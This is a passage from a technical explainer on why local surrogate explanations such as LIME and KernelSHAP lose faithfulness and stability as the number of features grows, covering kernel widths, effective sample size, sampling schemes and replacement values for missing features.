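# Why local surrogate explanations lose faithfulness and stability as inputs and models grow

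## What a local surrogate explanation is and what it promises

A local surrogate explanation accounts for a single prediction of a complex machine-learning model with a much simpler model that imitates the complex one near the input in question. The simple model is usually a short weighted sum, and its weights serve as the explanation. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced the best-known method of this kind, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. In their opening example, a model predicts that a patient has the flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can compare this list with what they know about flu and decide whether to trust the prediction.

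The complex model is a black box, meaning that a user can send it inputs and read its outputs but cannot follow the steps in between. A feature is one unit of the input that an explanation can credit, such as a column of a table, a region of an image or a word. The number of features, $d$, is also called the dimension. An attribution is the number that an explanation assigns to one feature, so a complete explanation is a list of $d$ numbers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes this list as distributing credit or blame for the prediction.

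These features can differ from the ones the black-box model uses. A text classifier may represent each word as a long list of numbers, while the explanation uses only whether each word is present. An image classifier takes three colour values per pixel, while LIME divides the image into super-pixels (contiguous patches of similar pixels) and treats each patch as one feature.

### How LIME builds an explanation

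Suppose a classifier rates a film review as positive. LIME makes several thousand altered copies of the review, called perturbed inputs, by deleting words. For each copy, it randomly picks how many words to keep and then which ones. It records the surviving words as a row of $d$ ones and zeros and runs the black-box model on the copy. It gives copies closer to the original review more weight, so a copy missing one word counts more than a copy missing most of them. Using these weights, it fits a linear model that predicts the black-box outputs from the ones and zeros, then displays the words with the largest coefficients. For images, LIME greys out super-pixels instead of deleting words.

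In symbols, for an input $x$ and a black-box model $f$, the explanation is

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G}\; \sum_{z,\,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g).$$

Here $g$ is a candidate surrogate from a family $G$ of readable models, $z$ is a perturbed input and $z'$ is its row of ones and zeros. The sum adds up the squared differences between the two models' outputs, each weighted by $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$, the kernel width, sets how quickly the weight falls as $z$ moves away from $x$. The last term, $\Omega(g)$, penalises complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to infinity for any surrogate with more than $K$ non-zero coefficients, which caps the explanation's length. That makes the exact problem intractable, so they first choose $K$ features with the lasso, a regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then fit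 the $K$ coefficients by least squares.

Tables need an extra step because it is unclear what deleting a value such as someone's age would mean. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, describe what the public software does by default. It splits each column into four bins at the quartiles of the training data, and the feature becomes "the value lies in the same bin as the explained input". For each perturbed input, it picks a random bin in each column and draws a value within that bin from a truncated normal distribution. A perturbed input that falls outside the explained input's bin in $k$ columns gets the weight $\exp(-k/2\nu^2)$, where $\nu$ is again a kernel width. The software generates 5,000 perturbed inputs and fits the sum by ridge regression, a form of least squares with a penalty on large coefficients, though the default penalty makes practically no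 difference.

The default kernel width grows with the number of features $d$. Garreau and von Luxburg give it as $\sqrt{0.75\,d}$, while *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018) gives $0.75\sqrt{d}$. For 100 features, the widths are 8.7 and 7.5. Other settings vary much more between users. Ribeiro and colleagues drew 15,000 perturbed inputs per explanation in their simulated experiments, while *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) used 200, with Gaussian noise and a kernel width of 0.1. Both set-ups count as LIME, but a finding about one may not hold for the other.

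### A surrogate worked by hand

Take the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ as the black-box model and explain its output at the point $(2, 1)$, where it equals 2. Near that point, a small increase in $x_1$ raises the output by 1 per unit and a small increase in $x_2$ raises it by 2 per unit. The tangent surrogate, the plane that touches the function there, is therefore

$$g(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 2x_2 - 2,$$

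with slopes 1 and 2 as the attributions. At $(2.1, 1.1)$ the function equals 2.31 and the surrogate 2.30, an error of 0.01. At $(3, 2)$ the function equals 6 and the surrogate 5, an error of 1. In general the error is $(x_1 - 2)(x_2 - 1)$, so it vanishes when only one feature moves and grows when both do. It comes entirely from the interaction, the joint effect of the two features, which [no single weight per feature can express](#).

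The kernel width, or more generally the spread of the perturbed inputs, determines how much of that error enters the fit. Suppose each copy adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$ to both features. Least squares then returns the slopes 1 and 2 for every value of $s$, but the root-mean-square error is $s^2$, which is 0.01 for $s = 0.1$ and 1 for $s = 1$. The same explanation therefore has a hundred times the error when it covers the larger region.

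Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, proved a general version of this. If a surrogate has a small error on one neighbourhood, there is another on which its error is at least as large as the smallest worst-case error that any surrogate in the family could achieve over all inputs. That bound is zero when the black-box model and the surrogate are both linear, so the theorem rules nothing out in that case. For a curved black-box model, asking which explanation is best only makes sense if the neighbourhood is specified.

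### KernelSHAP: the same regression with other weights

LIME's main rival comes from game theory. The Shapley value of a player in a cooperative game is the player's average contribution over all the orders in which the players could join. With features as players and the prediction as the payoff, Shapley values become attributions. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that LIME's objective yields exactly these values if one drops the penalty ($\Omega = 0$), keeps the squared error and replaces the exponential weights by

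$$\pi(z') = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(d-|z'|)},$$

where $|z'|$ is the number of features that a copy keeps. The resulting method is KernelSHAP. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, write it and LIME as one formula in which only the weights and the penalty differ.

The weights still differ considerably. With four features, a copy that keeps one, two or three of them gets a weight of 1/4, 1/8 or 1/4, respectively. A copy that has lost three features therefore counts as much as a copy that has lost one, whereas under LIME's kernel the weight always falls with distance. Copies that keep all the features or none get infinite weight, which forces the surrogate to match the black-box model exactly at those two points.

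The product $x_1 x_2$ at $(2, 1)$ shows what this does to the attributions. Let an absent feature take the value 0. Only four copies exist:

| Features kept | Output of $f$ | LIME weight ($\sigma = 1$) | KernelSHAP weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | 2 | 1 | infinite |
| $x_1$ only | 0 | 0.37 | 0.5 |
| $x_2$ only | 0 | 0.37 | 0.5 |
| neither | 0 | 0.14 | infinite |

With an intercept and no penalty, LIME's weights give the surrogate $-1.07 + 1.46\,z'_1 + 1.46\,z'_2$. For the unaltered input, it yields 1.86, while the black-box model outputs 2. KernelSHAP gives $z'_1 + z'_2$, which equals exactly 2. A very narrow kernel would move LIME's two attributions towards 2 each, and a very wide one towards 1 each. The tangent surrogate's coefficients were 1 and 2. All of these values are correctly calculated, but they measure different things. The tangent measures the effect of a slight change, while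 the on/off versions measure the effect of setting a feature to zero, averaged over the other feature in different ways. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) likewise reports that the choice between the two kernels strongly affects how non-linear effects are divided among the features. Sarpong and Commey survey the whole field and conclude that every attribution method depends on assumptions, which they ask researchers to report along with the numbers.

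### Fidelity, faithfulness and stability

Fidelity is the numerical agreement between the surrogate and the black-box model on a stated set of inputs. An explanation is faithful if it correctly identifies what the prediction depends on. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) note that some researchers use fidelity and faithfulness as synonyms, and prove that three common measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

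The distinction matters because a surrogate can have high fidelity without being faithful. Suppose a credit model uses only income, and income and neighbourhood wealth rise and fall together in the test cases. A surrogate that uses only neighbourhood wealth could match every output and still misstate what the model relies on. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, point out that fidelity can test faithfulness only on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.

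*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on that assumption from a different kind of surrogate, one language model standing in for another. It compared eleven models on yes/no questions. The median agreement between pairs of models (squared correlation) was 0.718 for their predictions, but only 0.451 for how much removing each sentence changed those predictions. The gap narrowed within groups of questions that had the same correct answer, and it reversed where both models answered correctly, so part of the high agreement on predictions came from models giving the same answer.

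Stability means that similar inputs receive similar explanations. LIME often failed this requirement in the experiments reported in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018). Stability can also conflict with faithfulness. *ExSum* (2022) gives the example of a decision tree whose first split sends inputs with values of 2.99 and 3.01 for one feature down different branches. If those branches use different features, a correct explanation has to change abruptly between two nearly identical inputs.

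Run-to-run variation is the difference between two explanations of the same input that arises only because the method drew different random copies. Because of this variation, Garreau and von Luxburg usually run LIME 100 times on each example. Tan and colleagues show two runs on the same image, each with 16,384 perturbed inputs. The two explanations have a Jaccard index below 0.4, where 1 means full overlap and 0 means none.

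### What LIME promises

Ribeiro and colleagues designed LIME to work on any model and to give explanations that people can read and that hold near the input. They tested its faithfulness on models whose workings they already knew. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees on book and DVD reviews so that no prediction used more than ten words, then measured how many of those words LIME found. On average, it found over 90 per cent. The test conditions favoured LIME, because each explanation could list ten words, enough to cover every relevant one, and the score counted only whether a word appeared, regardless of its weight.

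The best-known experiment in "Why Should I Trust You?" tested whether explanations are useful to people. The researchers deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, then showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Before seeing explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The classifier relied on one conspicuous cue, which is about the easiest case for an explanation that lists a few image regions.

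Ribeiro and colleagues also acknowledged that if hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, no one can be expected to understand it from a list of weights. They added that if the black-box model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

### The claim about many features

Confalonieri, Coba and colleagues (2021) make a stronger claim in *A historical perspective of explainable Artificial Intelligence*. They write that LIME's sampling method is "not applicable to situations in which feature spaces are high dimensional" or in which the black-box model has complex decision boundaries, the borders in input space where the predicted class changes. In such cases, they write, the surrogate must include more features to increase local fidelity, "to the detriment of interpretability". They then point to Anchors, a later method from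 LIME's inventors that produces if-then rules. They report no experiment in the passage and cite none for the claim.

Read literally, "not applicable" is wrong, because the sampling runs on any model that can be queried. Ribeiro and colleagues ran it on Inception, a large image network from Google. The claim is worth testing if it means that the explanations become less faithful or less stable, but it still combines high dimension with complexity, which can occur separately. A model that is linear in a thousand features is high-dimensional but not complex, and a linear surrogate can match it perfectly. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that tabular LIME, given enough perturbed inputs and no limit on explanation length, returns attributions proportional to such a model's coefficients. The product $x_1 x_2$ has only two features, yet no linear surrogate matches it throughout any region, however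 small. The remark about interpretability is a separate point about the cap $K$ on explanation length, and would hold even if sampling were perfect.

Dimension is also distinct from the size of the black-box model and the raw size of the input. A network with billions of parameters that reads a table of eight columns gives LIME eight features, while a logistic regression on 5,000 columns gives it 5,000. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, but after division into 20 super-pixels $d$ is 20. For Inception, Ribeiro and colleagues displayed ten super-pixels per predicted class.

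Larger models generally take longer to explain, because LIME runs the model once on every perturbed copy of the input. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 copies to explain a prediction from a forest of 1,000 decision trees, which took less than three seconds on a laptop. Explaining a prediction from Inception took around ten minutes. But the number of parameters does not appear in LIME's objective or in Garreau and von Luxburg's bound on how many copies a reliable fit requires. That bound depends on the number of features, the number of bins, the kernel width and the range of the model's outputs. A larger model may well be harder to imitate if its output changes more abruptly around the input, though a small model's output can also change abruptly.

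## Why "nearby" samples are far away when there are many features

A LIME explanation describes the black-box model near an input only if the perturbed samples that shape the fit are close to that input. LIME's samplers for tables and images alter each feature independently, so a sample is close to the original only when almost all of its features stay unchanged, which becomes less likely with every added feature. LIME uses a kernel to weight samples by their distance from the input. A wide kernel gives distant samples almost as much weight as close ones, so the surrogate describes the model's average behaviour over a large region. A narrow kernel gives distant samples little weight, and because nearly all samples are distant, the surrogate has little data to fit.

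### The default settings for tables

Tabular LIME picks one of four bins at random for each feature, so each feature has a 3/4 chance of landing outside the explained input's bin. With $d$ features, the number that change bins, $k$, averages $0.75d$, and the chance that none change is $(1/4)^d$. Among 5,000 perturbed inputs, the expected number that match the explained input in every bin is about 20 with four features, about one with six, and 0.005 with ten. Allowing up to one changed bin raises the ten-feature figure only to 0.15. However, the fit always includes one exact match because the software puts the unaltered input in the first row.

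The weight $\exp(-k/2\nu^2)$ could correct for this, but the default kernel width $\nu$ grows with $d$. At the width of $\sqrt{0.75d}$ that Garreau and von Luxburg give, a copy with the average number of changes gets a weight of $e^{-0.75d/1.5d} = e^{-1/2} \approx 0.61$ for any $d$. *Explaining the Explainer*, an earlier analysis by Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), puts the width at $0.75d$, which would make every weight close to 1 in a large table. LIME's documentation supports $0.75\sqrt{d}$, which lowers the typical weight to $e^{-2/3} \approx 0.51$ and gives a copy with every feature changed a weight of 0.41, again for any $d$.

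The effective sample size measures how much work the weights do. For weights $w_i$ it is $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$, which equals the number of samples when all weights are equal and 1 when a single sample carries all the weight. With the documented width and 5,000 perturbed inputs, the calculation gives:

| Features | Average number of changed bins | Expected copies sharing every bin | Range of about 95% of the weights | Effective sample size |
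|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 20 | 0.41–0.64 | 4,799 |
| 10 | 7.5 | 0.005 | 0.41–0.64 | 4,923 |
| 100 | 75 | practically 0 | 0.48–0.55 | 4,993 |

As the number of features grows, the copies' weights become more similar, because the share of features changed in each copy gets closer to 75 per cent. At 100 features, the kernel gives the copies nearly the same weight.

Garreau and von Luxburg reach the same conclusion from their formulas: at a large width the kernel is redundant, and one could give every perturbed input a weight of 1. In that limit, with $p$ bins per feature, the attribution of feature $j$ is

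$$\beta_j = \frac{p}{p-1}\Bigl(\mathbb{E}[f \mid \text{feature } j \text{ in its bin}] - \mathbb{E}[f]\Bigr).$$

This equals the average output when feature $j$ stays in its bin minus the average output when it leaves, while all the other features take random values from across the table. The explained input's other values don't affect the result. They don't affect the sampling either, because tabular LIME draws its perturbed inputs from the same distribution for every row. Only the ones and zeros and the weights differ between rows.

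Suppose a credit model has ten features and outputs 1 for applicants with low income, high debt and a short credit history, and 0 for everyone else. Each condition corresponds to one bin, and the explained applicant meets all three. Moving any one of these features out of its bin changes the output from 1 to 0, so each has a local effect of 1. With the documented width and unlimited samples, LIME gives each an attribution of only 0.07, because the other two conditions are both met in about one in fourteen of the weighted copies. The ranking is still correct, since the seven unused features get 0. But if a fourth feature shifts everyone's output by 0.1 when it leaves its bin, LIME ranks it above the three features with a local effect of 1.

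Laugel and colleagues documented this kind of failure in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity*. They found that a surrogate trained around an input can miss the nearby decision boundary and reflect the model's global behaviour instead. They concluded that adjusting the kernel width would not be enough to fix this.

### What a narrower kernel costs

*Explaining the Explainer* supplies the mathematics for pricing a narrower kernel. In that paper, Garreau and von Luxburg analyse a variant of LIME that draws Gaussian perturbations and weights them by ordinary Euclidean distance, $\pi = \exp(-\|x - \xi\|^2/2\nu^2)$, where $\xi$ is the explained input. If the perturbations are centred on $\xi$ and have a standard deviation of 1 in every feature, their formula for the average weight reduces to

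$$\mathbb{E}[\pi] = \left(\frac{\nu^2}{\nu^2+1}\right)^{d/2}.$$

Squaring a weight has the same effect as halving $\nu^2$, so the same formula yields the average squared weight. Dividing the square of the first average by the second gives the effective sample size of $n$ perturbed inputs:

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx n\left(1 - \frac{1}{(1+\nu^2)^2}\right)^{d/2}.$$

For $\nu = 1$, the effective sample size is $n \cdot 0.75^{d/2}$. With 5,000 perturbed inputs, this is about 1,190 at ten features, 4 at fifty and 0.003 at a hundred. At a hundred features, a user would therefore need roughly 1.8 million perturbed inputs to obtain the equivalent of one good input. In an actual run, the effective sample size cannot fall below 1, because some perturbed input always has the largest weight.

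The weighted copies that survive are also not very close. They behave like draws from a narrower Gaussian with variance $\nu^2/(1+\nu^2)$ in each feature, so their typical (root-mean-square) distance from the input is $\sqrt{d\,\nu^2/(1+\nu^2)}$. For 5,000 perturbed inputs:

| Kernel width | Typical distance, 10 features | Effective sample size, 10 features | Typical distance, 100 features | Effective sample size, 100 features |
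|---|---|---|---|---|
| no kernel | 3.2 | 5,000 | 10.0 | 5,000 |
| $0.75\sqrt{d}$ | 2.9 | 4,456 | 9.9 | 4,924 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 4,077 | 8.9 | 649 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 1,187 | 7.1 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 30 | 4.5 | $3 \times 10^{-19}$ |

With ten features, a user can still make the sample somewhat more local. A width of 1 brings the typical copy about a third closer and keeps over a thousand effective samples. With 100 features, a width of 2 cuts the effective sample size by 87 per cent but moves the typical copy only from 10 to 8.9 standard deviations away.

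The binned version of LIME has the same trade-off between keeping samples close to the explained input and keeping enough of them. With ten features, a kernel width of about 0.39 makes the perturbed inputs differ from the explained input in one feature on average, after weighting. At that width, 5,000 perturbed inputs have an effective sample size of 0.04. In its documentation for the explanation library Xplique, DEEL-AI tells users to adapt the kernel width to the size of their inputs, because otherwise all similarities end up close to 0.

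A wide kernel is harmless if the black-box model is linear over the whole sampled region. Otherwise, the surrogate averages over changes in the model's behaviour across that region.

### When the width changes the explanation

Garreau and von Luxburg trained a kernel regressor, a smooth non-linear model, on a wine data set. They then varied tabular LIME's kernel width and ran LIME 100 times at each setting with 1,000 perturbed inputs. One feature's attribution changed sign as the width varied, so a user could read the same feature as evidence for or against the same prediction.

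They also state that every attribution goes to 0 as the width does. This cannot hold for ordinary least squares in general, because their formula for linear models does not contain the width. In practice, the attributions vanish because once almost every weight is tiny, the ridge penalty outweighs the squared errors and pulls the coefficients to 0. Without a penalty and with unlimited samples, the attribution of feature $j$ would instead approach the effect of moving that feature alone out of its bin. This is the right quantity, but with a narrow kernel too few samples have enough weight to estimate it.

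LIME can also give an important feature an attribution of about 0 at a moderate width. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg tested LIME on the model $f(x) = 10x_1 - 10x_2$, which ignores eight other input features, using 10,000 perturbed inputs per run. At width 1, LIME gave the two active features attributions of about 11.4 and −4.1, although the model depends on both equally strongly. At width 0.53, the second feature's attribution dropped to about 0, while the first feature's stayed clearly different from 0.

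In this variant, the perturbed copies are centred on the mean of the data, and the kernel weights shift their centre towards the explained input. At one particular kernel width, the weighted centre is exactly in the middle of the input's bin. Copies inside and outside the bin then have the same weighted average of $x_2$, so the regression attributes no effect to $x_2$.

The default tabular scheme does not have this fault for linear models, but the number of bins can produce a similar one. Garreau and von Luxburg used LIME to explain a linear model with ten features, on data spread evenly between −10 and 10. LIME returned clear attributions with four bins per feature, but all ten were close to 0 with five. Each attribution is proportional to the difference between the feature's average value in the input's bin and its average over the other bins, which is zero when the input is in the central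 bin of five.

Garreau and von Luxburg recommend wide kernels to avoid the widths at which attributions vanish or change sign, and they consider the default width satisfactory. This is sensible advice for getting reproducible attributions, but it results in an explanation that averages over most of the dataset.

### Image weights of $10^{-70}$ or one half

Tan and colleagues diagnose the opposite problem in LIME for images. LIME hides each super-pixel with probability 1/2, so a typical copy is missing half the image. A copy with $k$ hidden super-pixels gets weight $\exp(-k/\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma = 0.25$ by default. If 10 of 20 super-pixels are hidden, the weight is $e^{-160}$, or about $10^{-70}$. A copy with one hidden super-pixel still gets only about $10^{-7}$, and the chance of drawing a copy with at most one hidden is about 2 in 100,000. With weights this small, the ridge penalty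 dominates the fit and shrinks the attributions towards 0.

The released code of LIME calculates something else. It measures the cosine distance between a copy's row of ones and zeros and a row of all ones. For a copy that keeps $m$ of $d$ regions, this distance is $1 - \sqrt{m/d}$. The code then takes the square root of the exponential kernel, which gives

$$\pi = \exp\left(-\frac{(1-\sqrt{m/d})^2}{2 \cdot 0.25^2}\right).$$

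With half the regions hidden, the weight is 0.50. For an image with 20 regions, the two formulas compare as follows:

| Hidden regions | Share of random copies | Weight according to Tan and colleagues | Weight in the released code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002% | $10^{-7}$ | 0.99 |
| 5 | 1.5% | $10^{-35}$ | 0.87 |
| 10 | 17.6% | $10^{-70}$ | 0.50 |
| 15 | 1.5% | $10^{-104}$ | 0.14 |

Tan and colleagues based their implementation on the official one, but their results look like what their own formula would produce. With 2,048 copies per image and a width of 0.25 or 0.5, they found values of $R^2$ (the share of the output's variation that the surrogate reproduces) near zero, meaning the surrogate was almost constant. Tiny weights and a penalty of 1 would produce that result. With weights of around one half, the total weight would be about 1,000, and a penalty of 1 would have little effect.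 Their diagnosis therefore applies to that combination of width and distance, but probably not to the released image explainer at its default settings. The released explainer's weighting tends to be too wide, as the tabular explainer's does.

A kernel width is meaningful only for a particular distance measure. If a user switches the image explainer from cosine to Euclidean distance but leaves the width at 0.25, the weight of a sample with ten hidden regions falls from 0.50 to about $10^{-35}$. Barrera-Vicent, Paluzo-Hidalgo and Gutiérrez-Naranjo study how to choose the width so that distances can be compared fairly (*The metric-aware kernel-width choice for LIME*). For tables that mix numbers and categories, even finding a suitable distance can be difficult (SLDS LMU, *LIME and Neighborhood*).

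Tan and colleagues also measured how far LIME's copies lie from the original image, which does not depend on the kernel. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the distance was about 0.7 times the image's own length (treating the image as one long list of pixel values). Blacking out a random half of an image would produce about that figure, since $\sqrt{1/2} \approx 0.71$. By default, the released code fills a hidden region with its average colour, which leaves the copies closer in pixel values but still removes half of the image's detail.

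LIME for text avoids much of the difficulty because its code first picks how many distinct words to delete, with every number from one to all of them equally likely. For a text of 100 distinct words, about 500 of 5,000 copies are therefore missing at most ten words. If the code instead deleted each word with probability 1/2, the chance of drawing such a copy would be about $10^{-17}$. The shortage of near copies comes from altering every feature independently at a high rate, so a different sampler can remove it. Coverage is still thin, because only about 50 copies are missing exactly one word, too few to test each of the 100 words alone.

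### Drawing samples close to the input

A more general remedy is to draw near copies directly and give each one full weight, instead of drawing distant copies and giving them little weight. Tan and colleagues show that every weighted scheme has an unweighted equivalent, in which the probability of drawing a copy is proportional to its old probability times its weight. For their version of LIME, this means keeping each region independently with probability $1/(1+e^{-1/\sigma^2})$, a method they call GLIME-Binomial.

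With 100 regions and $\sigma \approx 0.47$, GLIME-Binomial hides one region per copy on average. A user who instead hid regions by coin flips and weighted the copies to match the same neighbourhood would need about $10^{29}$ copies for the equivalent of one GLIME-Binomial copy. Reweighting distant samples therefore causes the effective sample size to collapse, and a method that samples locally avoids this.

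GLIME-Binomial still leaves the problem of choosing the width. At $\sigma = 0.25$, it hides each region with a probability of about one in nine million. For an image with 20 regions, 400 copies would almost certainly all be the unaltered image, and no method can tell one region's effect from another's using only those copies. Tan and colleagues report that GLIME-Binomial gives stable explanations at this width with only 200 to 400 copies. By their own formula, this stability is weak evidence of quality, since the runs may agree only because they contain no altered images.

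Their other main variant, GLIME-Gauss, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the input, so it doesn't need to fill missing regions with grey or black. It fits the surrogate without weights. As $\sigma$ shrinks, its attributions approach the gradient, the list of slopes of the tangent surrogate. Tan and colleagues compared the methods on 100 ImageNet photographs, and the GLIME variants generally had higher $R^2$ than LIME. But they scored each method on its own samples, and a smooth network is easier to imitate under slight noise than with half the image hidden. The higher scores therefore reflect a good fit on a smaller region, which is a different task from LIME's.

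They also asked people to rate the explanations from 1 to 5 in two experiments, each with ten participants. For correct predictions, GLIME averaged 3.37 and LIME 2.96. For incorrect predictions, GLIME averaged 3.42 and LIME 2.33. Participants judged how well an explanation matched their intuition or helped them understand an error, so the ratings do not measure local accuracy.

The LIME software has a setting, off by default, that centres the noise for continuous features on the explained input instead of the data's mean. The noise still has the same standard deviation as the training data, so with 100 features the typical copy is 10 standard deviations from that input, as in the row without a kernel above.

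Users of local sampling must choose the size of the neighbourhood, and more features make that choice harder. Gaussian noise of size $\sigma$ in each of $d$ features has a typical total length of $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. This probably explains why Tan and colleagues found that a surrogate fitted with noise of size $\sigma$ was most accurate on neighbourhoods with a radius larger than $\sigma$. "Nearby" can mean a small change in each feature or a small total change, and the difference between the two grows with $d$. To keep the total distance at 1, a user must limit the noise to 0.1 per feature with 100 features and to 0.01 with 10,000. The explanation then describes smaller and smaller changes to each feature, which may be too small to matter in practice.

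If the change per feature stays fixed, the surrogate's error can grow with the number of interactions between features. For the product $x_1x_2$, noise of 0.1 per feature left a root-mean-square error of 0.01. For a model that sums the products of all 4,950 pairs among 100 features, the error is 0.70. If only one pair interacts, the error stays at 0.01 however many other features there are.

Small noise also fails where the output is flat. A random forest's output changes only when a feature crosses one of the forest's thresholds. If the noise is too small to cross any threshold, all copies get the same output and every attribution is 0. For classifiers, Laugel and colleagues therefore centre the samples on a nearby part of the decision boundary instead of on the explained input. The surrogate then describes what separates this input from the other class.

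Khadka, Shree and colleagues (2025) develop this idea in *ABLE* (Adversarially Bracketed Local Explanation). ABLE first generates nearby points by adding bounded Gaussian noise to the input. For each point, it runs an adversarial attack, which searches for a minimal change that gives the point a different label. A second attack starts from the result and searches for a minimal change that restores the original label. The two attacked points bracket the boundary, and ABLE fits a linear model to all these pairs. In the paper's tests on six tabular data sets with three neural-network architectures, ABLE had higher fidelity and stability than existing methods.

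These boundary methods draw their samples where the predicted class changes, so it no longer matters that the output is flat around the input. However, a boundary shows only which changes would flip the label, not how much each feature contributes to a score. Each explanation also requires a search for the boundary, which takes either many extra queries or access to the model's gradients. With many features, that search can succeed by making tiny coordinated changes to all of them, and the resulting points may [resemble no real case](#).

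## Perturbed inputs that resemble no real case

A perturbed input can be close to the explained input and still be impossible. Tabular LIME and most other samplers alter each feature independently, so the perturbed copies lose the relations between features in real data. For example, a copy of a pensioner's record may keep the pension but change the age to nine. The black-box model still returns an output for that copy, and the surrogate is fitted to that output even though nothing in the training data resembled the copy.

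Suppose a table contains $m$ pairs of related features and a sampler independently breaks each pair with probability 0.2. A copy keeps all its pairs with probability $0.8^m$, which is 0.33 for five pairs and about 0.000014 for fifty. Among 5,000 copies, about 1,640 would be intact with five pairs, and most likely none with fifty. Real samplers can break pairs much more often. If two columns always fall into the same quartile, tabular LIME's default scheme separates them in three copies out of four, so with five such pairs only about 5 copies in 5,000 keep them all. The damage depends on the number of relations, not the number of features, so a table of a thousand independent columns would have no relations to break.

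### How models behave outside their training data

Breaking the relations between features distorts an explanation only if the model behaves differently on the impossible inputs that result. Hooker and Mentch (2019) examined when this happens in *Please Stop Permuting Features*. They studied permutation importance, which shuffles one column of a table and records how much the model's errors grow. This method rates a feature for the whole model instead of for one prediction, but shuffling breaks relations just as a local sampler does. If a table records both sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column makes the model predict outcomes for pregnant men.

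In one simulation, the outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Five features had a weight of 1, and two of these were strongly correlated (0.9). Random forests and neural networks trained on 2,000 rows made the correlated pair look more important than the other three, and often more important than a feature with a weight of 1.2. When all features were independent, the rankings were correct. Linear models ranked the features correctly in both cases because their slopes are the same everywhere. The distortion therefore requires both correlated features and a flexible model. Shuffling one feature of a correlated pair can create a row with a high value of that feature and a low value of its partner, a combination absent from the training data. Each tree in a forest then bases its prediction for that row on training rows at one end of the range or the other, so the prediction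 can jump even if the shuffled feature has no effect on the outcome.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, found that unrealistic inputs caused errors in explanations of single predictions. They generated rows of 20 features that were either all close to 0 or all close to 1. In one row out of a hundred, the first five features took the opposite value from the rest, and a forest learned to flag these outliers with perfect accuracy. An explanation of a flagged row counted as correct if those five features received the five largest attributions. When missing features were filled in from other rows, a quarter of the explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest. Mixing a row of zeros with a row of ones can create an artificial outlier, so the method was comparing real outliers with artificial ones. Drawing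 realistic replacements gave far fewer errors, but Frye and colleagues could sample from the exact distribution because they had written it.

### What stands in for a missing feature

A method that switches features off has to put something in their place. For the product $x_1x_2$ with replacement values $r_1$ and $r_2$, the Shapley value of the first feature is

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 - r_1)(x_2 + r_2),$$

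and the second has the same form with the indices swapped. At the point $(2, 1)$, replacing both features with 0 gives the attributions of 1 and 1 that KernelSHAP produced earlier. Replacing both with 1 gives 1 and 0. If $x_1$ is replaced with 3 and $x_2$ with 0, the attributions are −0.5 and 2.5, so the first feature now counts against the prediction.

In tables, zero is a common replacement value, but its meaning depends on how the column is coded. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, describe a linear model whose output is 10 lower for men than for women. If men are coded as 0, a man's sex gets an attribution of 0. If men are coded as 1, it gets −10, although the model and the man are the same. Replacing with the column's mean instead gives the same attribution under both codings, which is −5 if half the people are men. But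 that mean describes a person who is half male and half female, which matches no row in the table.

Averaging over many replacement values avoids relying on a single one. The values can be drawn uniformly from each column's range, separately from each column's observed values, or from whole rows of the data. Drawing whole rows keeps the missing features consistent with one another, but not with the features that stay.

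For images, Tan and colleagues list black, a blurred version of the region and the region's average colour as common replacements for a hidden region. If a region already matches its replacement, hiding it changes nothing, so it cannot get credit for the prediction. A black cat's fur would get an attribution of about 0 when hidden regions are replaced with black. The same happens to a patch of clear blue sky when the replacement is the region's average colour, even if the classifier relies on that blue.

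Deleting a word from a text can leave a sentence that is ungrammatical or means the opposite. Suppose a sentiment model gives "not bad" a score of 0.7 and "bad" a score of 0.1. Deleting "not" lowers the score by 0.6. If a sampler instead replaces "not" with "hardly" and the model gives "hardly bad" a score of 0.6, the drop is only 0.1. Replacing the word with a neutral placeholder keeps the word order, but if the placeholder never appeared in the model's training data, it may itself affect the score.

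### Marginal or conditional Shapley values

Researchers have argued longest about this choice in the case of Shapley values. Let $S$ be the set of features that a copy keeps, and let $\bar S$ be the missing ones. The marginal version draws the missing features from the data without looking at the kept ones, and the conditional version draws them from cases that share the kept values:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr].$$

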